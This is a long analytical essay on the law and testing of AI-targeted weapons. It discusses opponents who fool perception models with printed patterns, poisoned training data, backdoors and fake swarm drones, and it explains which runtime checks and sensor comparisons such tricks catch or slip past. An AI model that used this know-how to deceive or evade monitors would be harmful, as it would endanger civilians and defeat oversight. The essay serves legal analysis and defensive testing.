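Kwik proposes a wider test, under which an attacker's duties would pass to the opponent if violent results are foreseeable, even if the opponent didn't want them. Kwik argues that many patterns that deceive the model are imperceptible, so even the most reasonable deployer may be unable to respond before the weapon fires. If the opponent doesn't owe an attacker's duties in such a case, nobody who could prevent the harm owes them.

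### What the opponent knew and wanted

The table shows who would owe the attacker's duties in five versions of the market case. The three approaches give different answers only in the intermediate versions.

| What the opponent does | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives shoppers patterned bags so that the weapon will shoot them | Opponent | Opponent | Opponent |
| Makes the weapon fire on one of the deployer's own vehicles, parked by the stalls | Opponent | Opponent | Opponent |
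| Makes the weapon see tanks at random across the town, wanting only to waste its shots | Deployer | Probably the deployer | Opponent |
| Hides its truck from the weapon, with no idea what the weapon will do next | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Poisons training data so that the model will fire more readily next month | Deployer | Deployer | Usually the deployer |

In the case of the bags, the opponent has no proportionality assessment to make because it is directing violence at civilians, which no military advantage can justify. But the deployer's own vehicle is a lawful target for the opponent. If the opponent makes the weapon fire on that vehicle, it must weigh the advantage of destroying it against the expected harm to the shoppers, and take precautions. Kwik suggests that the opponent might trigger the deception only when few civilians are nearby.

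The approaches give different answers in the case of the random tanks. Suppose the false detections appear evenly across the town, a quarter of which is housing and market stalls, and the weapon fires three times. The chance that at least one shot lands among the houses or stalls is 58%. An opponent who knows the town can foresee this without wanting it, which makes the opponent the attacker under Kwik's test but not under the Oslo Manual. If the opponent also wanted the weapon to fire indiscriminately, it would be responsible under the Oslo Manual too.

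Kwik concedes that it is hard to say how certain a result must be to count as foreseeable. The results of poisoning data to make a model more aggressive will usually not qualify, because the deployer decides where and when to use the weapon. The results of a backdoor are much more likely to qualify, because the opponent chooses when it takes effect.

Kwik's test may prohibit too much. If the opponent counts as the attacker, its deception will almost always be an indiscriminate attack, because it cannot direct the random shots at a specific military objective. Yet an opponent can also foresee that an inflatable tank at the edge of a village will draw fire towards civilians, and the treaty lists decoys as lawful ruses. The reason for treating patterns differently is that the deployer often can't detect them, but the test depends on what the opponent could foresee. It would fit that reason better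 if the attacker's duties passed to the opponent only when the deployer had no reasonable chance of discovering the deception.

Boothby replied in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), in remarks he describes as preliminary. He sees a strong argument that a state becomes the attacker if it takes complete control of an incoming weapon and uses it to harm the state that fired it. He finds it hard to call it an attack when a state deflects the weapon without directing it at a new target. He expects many cases between these two where it will be hard to tell the attacker from the victim, and he hopes Kwik's new research project will bring some clarity.

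### What the deployer still owes

Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, an opponent's violations do not release the deployer from its duties to civilians. Kwik compares the situation to the use of human shields, where an attacker may not carry out a disproportionate strike and blame the excess deaths on whoever put the civilians there. Similarly, a commander who has learned of the bags and lets the munition keep firing cannot blame the opponent for the deaths.

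The deployer must also protect its systems against deception, monitor them and intervene when they endanger civilians. Kwik limits this responsibility to deceptions that are foreseeable and identifiable. An army that trained its model on images of unknown origin is therefore easier to blame than one that took every reasonable step to secure its data and still missed a sophisticated backdoor. A commander may place some trust in a system that has passed its weapons review, but may not ignore signs in the field that someone has compromised it.

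The Cyber Law Toolkit supports a duty to secure weapons against intrusion as far as feasible, and bases it on the duty to take precautions. It acknowledges that states have not yet explicitly endorsed this reading.

"Identifiable" should not excuse the commander too easily. The commander may be unable to recognise the pattern on the bags, but after years of published experiments almost certainly knows that such patterns exist. Some precautions work even if the commander cannot identify the pattern. The commander could set the munition to attack only trucks, keep it away from markets, or require an officer to look at the video before it fires on a person. After an unexplained shooting, the duty to suspend the attack applies whether the cause was an enemy pattern or an ordinary fault.

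Suppose the commander discovers the deception seconds before impact and can only steer the munition into an empty car park. The Cyber Law Toolkit treats this as cancelling one attack and starting another, which appears unlawful because it is directed at a civilian object. It acknowledges that the commander then has conflicting obligations. Haque would treat a diversion made solely to spare civilians as a cancellation, which is much easier to reconcile with the purpose of the rule.

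Both sides can also be attackers. According to the Toolkit, launching a missile remains an attack even if the other side diverts it, and the diversion may be a second attack. Kwik's proposal is better read as holding each side responsible for its own act than as transferring all responsibility to the opponent. The commander answers for activating the munition near a market, and the opponent answers for making it falsely detect rifles there.

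### Harm that neither side had to weigh

Whether the opponent has attacked anyone may depend on who controls the market, because Article 49 requires violence "against the adversary". In one of the Cyber Law Toolkit's examples, a defending state hacks an incoming missile and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood of the state that launched it. This counts as an attack even though the defender was trying to save its own civilians. In another example, the defender deliberately sends the missile into a neighbourhood under its own control so that it can accuse the launching state of a war crime. Because that violence is not directed against the adversary, it is not an attack. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (Van Benthem, 2021) also treats sending a missile back at the adversary as an attack, and turns to human rights law for redirection onto people under the redirecting state's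 control.

Kwik's later version of the market case, in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), is set in a town that the deployer occupies. A vendor gives civilians turtle figurines that the deployer's sentry guns classify as rifles, and the guns kill dozens of people. Because the deployer controls the town, the opponent's act fits the Toolkit's definition of an attack. The market road in the earlier case is probably under the opponent's control, since an enemy army truck can park beside the stalls. If so, by the Toolkit's reasoning, handing out the bags there would not be an attack by the opponent, however many shoppers it meant to kill.

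This can leave a gap in responsibility for the civilian harm. If no reasonable commander could have foreseen the deception, the deployer's proportionality assessment was acceptable even though it left out the eleven deaths. The opponent had no duty to assess proportionality if it was not an attacker.

Other rules cover part of the gap. The opponent must still take constant care to spare civilians and, as far as feasible, protect those under its control from the dangers of military operations. Kwik argues that the opponent must not use a deception that will obviously make a weapon attack uncontrollably in a crowded street. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, a state that deliberately causes the deaths of people under its own jurisdiction violates their right to life. But these rules do not require an opponent who merely foresees some deaths to weigh them against the military advantage of saving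 its truck. Human rights treaties are also addressed to states, so they are less useful against an armed group.

Responsibility is harder to assign for some systems. An opponent might insert fake drones into a swarm and send misleading messages to the others. Kwik warns in a Lieber Institute article that both sides may be unable to predict what the swarm will then do, in which case a test based on foresight cannot determine who is mainly responsible. If the opponent instead corrupts a decision-support system, an officer still decides whether to strike, so responsibility would depend on whether it was reasonable for the officer to follow the system's advice and whether the opponent could foresee that the officer would.

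### Diverted drones in the Baltic states

In 2026, several Ukrainian drones aimed at Russia ended up in the Baltic states. On 7 May, one exploded at a Latvian oil storage site, damaging empty tanks. Latvia formally protested to Russia, and Ukraine's foreign minister said investigations had proved that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones using electronic warfare. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* discusses who is responsible.

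Most reports blamed false satellite navigation signals, which do not deceive a perception model. But the article raises the possibility that jamming forced a drone to rely on onboard AI, which then mistook the Latvian terminal for a similar one in Russia. If so, the interference and the model's error together caused the damage.

The article concludes that Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty either way, because such a violation requires neither intent nor foresight. It takes "against" in the ban on using force against another state to imply a purpose, but would accept wilful disregard of a known risk as enough. Similar incidents in March should have alerted both Russia and Ukraine to that risk.

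These conclusions concern Latvia's rights as a state outside the conflict and don't establish who owes a proportionality assessment. No government appears to have taken a public position on Kwik's test. A manual on the international law that applies to AI in warfare is due to be drafted by 2027, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik* lists Kwik as a member of the drafting team.

### Soldiers whom the model takes for medics

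Deceptions that stop a weapon from firing raise other questions. Suppose the opponent's soldiers wear sunglasses that make the munition's model label them as medical personnel. The munition does not fire on them, and they kill two members of the patrol it was guarding.

Article 37(1) prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. This means leading the adversary to believe that someone is entitled to legal protection, intending to betray that confidence. A soldier who dresses as a medic to get close enough to shoot clearly commits perfidy. Here, however, no person believed that the soldiers were medics. Kwik prefers to read the article as referring to a person's confidence, since a machine only executes its program. On the opposite view, the munition is an extension of the commander's will, so deceiving it deceives the commander. The case for perfidy is stronger if an officer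 sees the label "medical personnel" on a screen and calls off a strike because of it.

The opponent may also not know which label it has produced. Its engineers may see only that the munition ignores anyone wearing the sunglasses, which would make it hard to show that they meant to abuse the protection of medics. If the soldiers used the sunglasses only to retreat, they would not have killed, injured or captured anyone, so Article 37(1) would not apply.

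The wording favours Kwik's reading, but the purpose of the rule supports the opposite one. The deployer programmed the munition to spare medics because the law protects them. If opponents exploit that, armies will have a reason to make their weapons ignore the label, and real medics will be in greater danger. Painting a red cross on an army truck is easier to judge, because it misuses a protective emblem whether a person or a camera sees it.

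### Civilians who do not exist

An opponent can also protect its truck by making the model falsely detect dozens of civilians around it, so that the expected harm looks excessive. Article 51(7) prohibits using real civilians as human shields.

Kwik's first instinct is that invented civilians are not human shields, because the deception puts nobody in danger. He compares it to spreading a false rumour that families live beside an arms depot, though he accepts that one could argue either way. The treaty's wording supports him, since it prohibits using the "presence" or movements of civilians, and here no civilians are present.

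The answer changes if the opponent deliberately parks the truck beside five real shoppers for protection and uses a pattern to make them look like fifty. The opponent is then using the five shoppers to shield the truck, and faking the rest of the crowd does not excuse that.

### Proving what happened

A test that depends on the opponent's state of mind is hard to apply after the event. The opponent can collect the bags, classify its plans or claim that the pattern was decoration. Kwik proposes inferring intent from the technique. An opponent who triggers a backdoor as shoppers arrive has so much control over the result that it almost certainly wanted it. A general loss of accuracy is much weaker evidence of intent. Boothby also concedes that intent is likely to be hard to prove. Kwik responds that the test is mainly meant to guide parties acting in good faith, who need to know beforehand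 whether they are about to launch an attack.

Criminal cases would be even harder. In his Lieber Institute article, Boothby asks whether the perpetrator is the person who fired the weapon or the one who interfered with it. He also questions whether criminal law can sensibly apply when one side's AI selects the target and the other side's AI redirects the weapon.

The deployer is probably the only party able to work out what went wrong, because it has the weapon, the video and the model. Kwik therefore stresses the importance of keeping records and assessing each deployment afterwards. But the deployer also has a conflict of interest, because an army whose weapon has killed eleven shoppers would rather blame a pattern the enemy used to deceive the model than admit that the model was bad.

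Independent investigators could test that claim by running the same version of the model on the recovered bags and on hundreds of ordinary ones. If the model mistakes only the recovered bags for rifles, deliberate deception becomes much more likely. If it also mistakes many ordinary bags for rifles, the fault probably lies with the model. But the army may refuse to hand over the model, because an opponent who obtained a copy could use it to design the next pattern.

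## What testing, legal review and monitoring can establish

Investigators can rerun a model after a strike, but a commander needs evidence beforehand. To rely reasonably on the perception model above the market road, the commander must know its error rates there well enough to decide whether to strike. That knowledge has to come from tests, the legal review of the weapon, and controls applied during its use.

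### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers show the model 300 scenes with people in them, and it detects people in every one. The model may still miss people sometimes. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers look for the value of *p* at which so clean a result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

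Under the statistical rule of three, testers can be 95% confident that a model misses people in less than 1% of scenes if it completes 300 test scenes without a miss. If it misses people in one scene, they need 473 scenes to support the same claim, and if it does so in two, they need 628. A model that misses people in 0.5% of scenes, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 scenes without a miss.

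The bound applies only to the mix of scenes in the test. A munition might have to work over four terrains, in four kinds of weather and at three ranges, which makes 48 combinations. If testers spread 300 clean trials evenly across them, each combination gets about six, and six clean trials show only that the miss rate in that combination is below 39%. To show that the miss rate is below 1% in each combination, testers need 48 × 300 = 14,400 clean trials. Even a model that missed people in only one scene in a thousand would have less than a one in a million chance of getting through them all without a miss.

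Some combinations that should fail would also pass by luck. A model with a miss rate of exactly 1% everywhere has a 5% chance of passing in each one, so it would pass in two or three of the 48. Testers who want 95% confidence in all 48 bounds at once need nearly 33,000 trials. Testing by day and by night would double that.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the 300 images come from ten flights, and the model gets all the images from a flight right or all of them wrong. The testers then have ten trials, not 300, and can only conclude that the miss rate is below 26%.

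A model that misses people in 8% of occupied scenes, like the one in the earlier example, would almost certainly fail any of these tests, but testers can still estimate its miss rate. If it misses the people in 24 of 300 occupied scenes, the true rate is probably between 5% and 12%. If civilians are present in 10% of scenes, five at a time, the expected casualties after a "clear" report are between 0.03 and 0.07. That estimate is precise enough for a commander who would make the same decision at either figure.

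Ordinary testing can therefore support a proportionality judgement at a tolerable cost when the conditions are few and nobody is interfering with the system. Local trials may be the most useful. An army could fly the munition's camera, without a warhead, over the market road for a week, have analysts label the video, and compare their labels with the model's. This would reveal problems caused by the place or the season, but not a deception that the opponent had yet to use.

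### Testing by attack

Even 14,400 error-free trials set no limit on the error rate against an opponent who searches for failures, because the rule of three holds only if the scenes in use come from the same source as the test scenes. If one tarpaulin pattern in a million hides a truck, testers drawing patterns at random need about three million draws for a 95% chance of finding such a pattern.

In attack testing, a red team searches for errors instead of testing randomly drawn cases, ideally with several levels of access, from watching the weapon in use to having a copy of the model. If the team succeeds, the army knows that the error is possible and roughly what it takes to produce. The army learns much less from a failed attempt. If ten teams work separately and all fail, then by the same arithmetic as for the ten flights, another team of the same kind could still have up to a 26% chance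 of success. That limit probably doesn't apply to an enemy laboratory that has spent two years studying a captured munition.

Attack testing is still useful because it shows which errors an attacker can easily cause. Suppose a red team needs four days and a roll of printed fabric to hide a truck, but after six weeks it still can't make the model mistake a shopper for a fighter. The army should expect the model to miss some targets, but it has some evidence that the error that would kill civilians is hard to cause. If the results were reversed, the army would have a strong reason not to let the munition attack people at all. The team has to repeat the tests each time the model is retrained, since a pattern that failed against one version may succeed against the next.

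Both kinds of test should cover the whole weapon. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, concludes that nobody can fully assure the weapons' reliability in operations, partly because their subsystems interact unpredictably. The review cites only one study for this, on drones under external attack, and nobody can fully assure the reliability of a scout or a missile either. But the point about subsystems is sound, because a model that performs well on stored images may do worse on images from a shaking camera or on video that the data link has compressed.

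### What the weapons review covers

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC considers such reviews critical for every state, including those outside the treaty. The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy. States conduct these reviews themselves, and few publish the results.

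A reviewer cannot say in advance whether a strike on the truck beside the market would be disproportionate. The review has to establish whether, in the places where the army plans to use the munition, users can direct it and limit its effects well enough for a commander to make that judgement. The words "some or all" also allow a conditional answer. If the tests covered open roads but not towns, the reviewer can approve the munition for open roads only.

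According to the ICRC, the reviewer must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful when used in its normal or expected manner and circumstances. The weapon must therefore be predictable enough for the reviewer to anticipate how it will operate. The reviewer need not consider every possible misuse, just as a rifle is not unlawful merely because a soldier can shoot a civilian with it.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether "expected" use includes an opponent's countermeasures. Countermeasures resemble misuse because someone else carries them out, and a reviewer could never consider every pattern an opponent might print to fool the system. It would also be odd if an opponent could make a weapon unlawful by threatening to deceive it.

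Opponents disguise themselves in every war, so use against disguised targets is part of a weapon's normal use. An army cannot forbid such disguise the way it can forbid its own soldiers to misuse a weapon. A review of a heat-seeking missile that assumed no aircraft would release flares would not assess the missile under realistic conditions. The better reading is therefore that a review should cover the kinds of countermeasure known at the time, such as paint, decoys and printed patterns, without having to predict the particular pattern. A 2021 paper by the chair of the Geneva expert group, which the ICRC cites, calls for reviews with "sufficient confidence" about a weapon's effects in its normal or expected uses. It is hard to see how a review could provide that confidence if nobody had tried to deceive the weapon.

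### When an update calls for a new review

In the ICRC's view, a state must repeat the legal review if it modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function or effects. For an autonomous weapon, that includes any change, for example through machine learning, that affects how it selects or engages targets.

Taken literally, this covers almost every retraining, because engineers retrain a model to change what it selects. The practical objection is that an army that updates its models every month will not wait for legal review, or that its lawyers will approve every update they are sent.

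American policy on counter-drone weapons suggests how an army in a hurry might respond. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026. Under the memo, lawyers should complete reviews of such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". If testing points to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected version in November, so some of the wording may have changed.

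Ten days may be enough for lawyers to read a set of test results, and that period starts only when they receive them. The condition for repeating a safety review is a bigger problem. Only a test can show whether a retrained model carries new risk, so officials can't skip the test on the grounds that there is no new risk. In the earlier example, the retrained model looked like an improvement until someone counted the people it missed.

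The same memo requires officials to use test results that another service or agency has already accepted, so that commanders facing the same threat get approvals faster. Reusing results makes sense for a radio or a gun mount but is riskier for a perception model, which may perform differently on the same enemy drone over a different landscape.

One way to review continuously is to approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical AI describe planned updates and the tests each one must pass, then release those updates without a new application. For the munition, a reviewer might accept any retrained version that still detects at least 90% of people, including children and crowds, in a set of images that the developers never see. Any other change would go back to the lawyers. This approach would keep pace with monthly updates, but it would catch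 only the kinds of deterioration that the reviewer thought to measure.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose to enforce such approvals in software. A registry would hold a digital fingerprint of the model that passed review. Software would repeatedly check the system against that fingerprint, and an unauthorised update would end the system's authority to act. This should prevent a crew from unknowingly using an unreviewed version. However, a changed fingerprint doesn't show whether the model has got worse, and the fingerprint stays the same when a model drifts. They also propose comparing the system's conduct with a pattern of normal operation, which might reveal some drift. Blycha and colleagues are advocating their own design, and they list empirical validation among its open questions.

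### The American directive on testing

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current public version dates from January 2023. It is best known for requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its testing rules are at least as important here. Developers must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adaptive adversaries who take realistic and practicable countermeasures. American weapons must therefore be tested against an opponent who reacts, a point that Article 36 leaves open.

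The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request an operator's input. A weapon that changes after its operational tests, including through machine learning, must be tested again. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive this requirement in urgent cases.

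The requirement to test against an adaptive adversary does not set an error rate, a confidence level or a number of trials. An afternoon of trials with inflatable tanks and a year of red-team work could both count as such a test, so the protection depends on who runs the tests and how demanding they are.

The directive's future is unclear. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. The deadline passed in early September, and in November Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence on whether the update had happened. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions. These definitions matter for testing because they determine which weapons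 need the senior officials' approval.

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be robust, which it defines as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Tests can only sample such conditions. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, to be published "where appropriate", and a plan that should include an AI test range if Congress funds it.

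### Who is left to run the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently assesses whether the Pentagon's weapons work. Under Directive 3000.09, it also oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and eliminate any functions that the law did not require. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

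Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the main figures from that audit. Hegseth's order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, though the number had risen to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route. Its staff fear that the armed services could use such routes to avoid the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires.

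Staff also reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which is close to what testers need to imitate an opponent who jams and deceives. According to GAO, a halted support contract cut off test data for about two months. The audit found a risk that faults would go undetected, but did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. GAO has separately found that the Pentagon's testing policies for most of its weapons spending largely leave out practices such as iterative testing, which is especially important for a model that changes every month.

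Outsiders can now check less of this. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that DOT&E has taken its annual reports off its public website, although the law requires their publication. A Pentagon official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, since a list of the conditions in which a model fails would help anyone trying to deceive it. But the Pentagon could withhold that list and still publish whether the weapon was tested against deception.

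Responsibility for testing autonomous weapons may move closer to the people who want them fielded. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach its first operating stage by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force as the body to watch for the operational testing, training and deployment of autonomous systems. It adds that a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside operators may learn of new enemy tricks sooner, but they will also find it harder to fail a weapon that their own commander is waiting for.

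Monitoring after fielding looks weaker still. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each responsible for one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and six had identified risks in operational use. Ten officials are too few to represent all the projects, and some of their projects were at an early stage. But if the people responsible for a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it, a commander has little reason to assume someone will notice when it drifts.

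Australia, which is bound by Article 36, puts more emphasis on who is accountable for a system. Blycha and colleagues describe policy settings that Australia's defence department published in March 2026. Each function that uses AI must have an identifiable Accountable Officer, and nobody can transfer that accountability to the technology. The officers must document each delegation of authority, and the link between a system's inputs and outputs must be traceable. Controls run from legal review to separate decisions to deploy the system and to use it.

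The separate decision to use a system is valuable because it gives someone a reason to check in November whether tests from June still apply. The American directive specifies more precisely what a test must show, while the Australian settings make it clearer whom to ask for the results. A named officer still wouldn't know the error rate under attack if the system hadn't been tested against an adaptive opponent.

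### Controls during use

Controls on the weapon can make up for some of what tests leave unknown. The table shows how well five of these controls work against the three ways the perception model can fail.

| Control | New environment | Drift | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing unfamiliar inputs | Catches scenes that look unusual | Catches new paint, misses changes in frequency or meaning | Catches crude oddities, misses patterns made to look familiar |
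| Comparing sensors | Catches conditions that defeat only one sensor | Misses a change in who uses a vehicle | Catches tricks that fool one sensor, misses those that fool both |
| Limits to tested conditions | Catches departures that the weapon can detect | Misses change inside the limits | Misses attacks inside the limits |
| Expiry dates | Miss it | Catch gradual decay, miss sudden change | Miss it, though a retrained model may resist an old trick |
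| Records | Reveal it afterwards | Reveal it afterwards | May reveal it afterwards |

A drift alarm compares batches of images, but a weapon can also check each scene before acting on it. Before a model assigns labels, it turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the average *μ* of these features over the tested images and a matrix *Σ* of how they vary together. For a new scene with features *z*, the software calculates

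distance² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

The distance measures how far the scene is from the average, scaled by how much the features normally vary. If it is too large, the weapon does not attack.

Suppose this check refuses 80% of snowy scenes, easy and hard alike, and the model misses the people in half of all snowy scenes that contain them. Out of 100 such scenes, the weapon would wrongly treat 50 as clear without the check and about ten with it. But the model would still miss the people in half of the scenes that the check lets through, so a "clear" report in snow would be no more reliable than before.

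If a weapon is designed to hold fire when its input is unfamiliar, an opponent can protect a truck by painting it strangely. The deployer loses a target, but holding fire doesn't endanger nearby civilians. For a gun that protects a base from incoming missiles, failing to fire could get people killed, so the safe response to an unfamiliar input depends on the weapon.

Comparing sensors works best when the army uses different rules for detecting targets and people. The weapon should require both a colour camera and a thermal camera to identify the army truck, but count a person if either camera detects one. Suppose the colour camera misses the people in 8% of occupied scenes, the thermal camera misses them in 10%, and their errors are independent. Both cameras will then miss them in only 0.8% of those scenes. If each camera also reports people in 5% of empty scenes, the combined false alarm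 rate is almost 10%, but that increase is usually acceptable to spare people.

But the errors will rarely be independent. If a concrete roof hides everyone from both cameras in 3% of occupied scenes, the combined miss rate cannot fall below 3%. Neither camera can detect that a grain lorry has changed hands, and an opponent can put a heater inside a decoy to imitate the heat of a real target.

Limits on use also reduce the amount of testing needed. An army that confines the munition to one terrain, two kinds of weather and one range has two combinations to test instead of 48, and needs 600 clean trials instead of 14,400. But the limits don't account for other changes in the places where use is permitted. If families have come back to the town, the weapon will still attack on a permitted road in permitted weather.

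Approvals could expire after a set period, like those in Hegseth's counter-drone memo, though that memo uses time-limited approvals to get weapons to operators before the paperwork is complete. Approvals could also lapse after certain events. The capture of an intact munition, the first snow, a report of requisitioned lorries or the reopening of a school would each be a good reason to suspend approval until someone has repeated the relevant tests. This would cover sudden changes that occur before a fixed expiry date, as long as the news reaches whoever can withdraw the approval.

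Records of a strike can help protect people only in later strikes, and only if investigators can work out what the model got wrong. To do that, investigators need the model's version, its thresholds, the approval in force and the video. In the system that Blycha and colleagues propose, the standard record of each event includes a digest of the input, a short code that can prove nobody has altered a file. An investigator can't run a model on a digest, so the army would also have to switch on the system's optional, fuller "black box" recording.

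A loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, along with any video it has not already transmitted. An opponent may prevent transmission by jamming the link.

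## Human supervision and limits on use

Tests, legal reviews and onboard controls leave part of the model's error rate unknown. An army can respond by having a person supervise the weapon and stop its mistakes, or by using it only where its mistakes would do little harm.

### What a supervisor can add

Suppose an officer must approve every strike that the munition above the market road proposes. Approval makes a strike safer only if the officer rejects wrong proposals more often than right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

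odds after approval = odds before × P(approves | military) ÷ P(approves | civilian)

In the earlier example, the model flagged 90 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones. An officer who approves 95% of the military vehicles and 10% of the civilian ones approves about 86 military and 10 civilian vehicles, so 90% of the approved targets are military. If the officer instead approves 98% of both, about 88 military and 97 civilian vehicles are approved, and the military share is 48%, the same as without review.

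To do better than that, the officer needs evidence that doesn't come from the model. A screen that shows only "military truck, 0.92" and the number six provides none. Live video helps because the officer can see that the shoppers are carrying bags, whatever the model has labelled them. But the video comes from the same camera the model uses, so it won't show the people under the awnings, and it can't show who is using a grain lorry. The officer needs another source for those facts, such as a drone at a lower angle, a patrol, or an intelligence report about requisitioned lorries.

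Missed civilians are harder to catch than false targets. If the software wrongly marks a truck as a target, it draws a box around the truck, and the officer can look and disagree. Nothing on the screen marks a person the model has missed, so the officer has to search the whole scene as if there were no model, which takes up the time the software was supposed to save. If one officer supervises twelve munitions, each generates a strike proposal every ten minutes, and a proper check takes 90 seconds, the officer needs 18 minutes to check the proposals that arrive every ten minutes.

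When an officer has more proposed attacks to review than they can handle, the outcome depends on whether the weapon needs approval to fire. If it does, the queue grows and the army loses targets. If the officer only has a veto, the weapon fires while they are busy with something else. Jamming that cuts the weapon's link to the officer has the same effect, because a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while one subject only to a veto attacks.

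### Experiments on automation bias

People who work with a computer tend to accept its output instead of looking for evidence themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. It leads people to act on wrong advice, or to miss something because the computer did not report it. In the market example, the first error would be striking the trader's truck, and the second would be overlooking the family behind the stalls.

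In "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured how people respond when an automated aid misses events or gives wrong instructions. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always right. Half of the students also had an aid that told them when something needed attention. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it responded to 97% of those events. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

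"Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task" (2007), by Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman, used a task closer to targeting. Participants matched enemy units with friendly artillery, using software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The software's errors reduced participants' accuracy more when it was right 80% of the time. They also reduced accuracy more when the software recommended a decision than when it only organised the information.

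Improving a model can lead its supervisor to trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors. For example, if a model is wrong 20% of the time and its supervisor catches half of the errors, errors get through in 10% of cases. If an improved model is wrong 5% of the time and its supervisor catches one error in ten, errors get through in 4.5% of cases. The army is better off with the improved model until an opponent finds a way to make it wrong half the time. If the supervisor still catches only one error in ten, errors then get through in 45% of cases.

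Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how people decide whether to kill in "Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill" (2024). More than 500 participants briefly saw aerial images marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and decided what it showed and whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level of chance. They had no good reason to think the robot knew more than they did, although they were unsure to begin with and taking advice can be sensible when unsure.

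Knowledge of AI helps people judge its advice, though knowing a little may be worse than knowing nothing. In "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little were most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most.

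Skill at reading images only partly protects people from being misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. In "Automation Bias in Mammography" (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced.

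None of these experiments had officers count civilians in drone footage, and most used volunteers with nothing at stake, so the percentages will not carry over to a military command post. An army could measure its own rates by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into an officer's training queue and recording how often the officer corrects the model. Airports use a similar method to check whether screeners are paying attention, inserting pictures of fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage. Without data on its own officers, an army does not know how much their approval protects against the model's errors in a proportionality judgement.

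### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies objects on radar and can launch missiles at them automatically or with a crew's approval. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its crew of two. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot.

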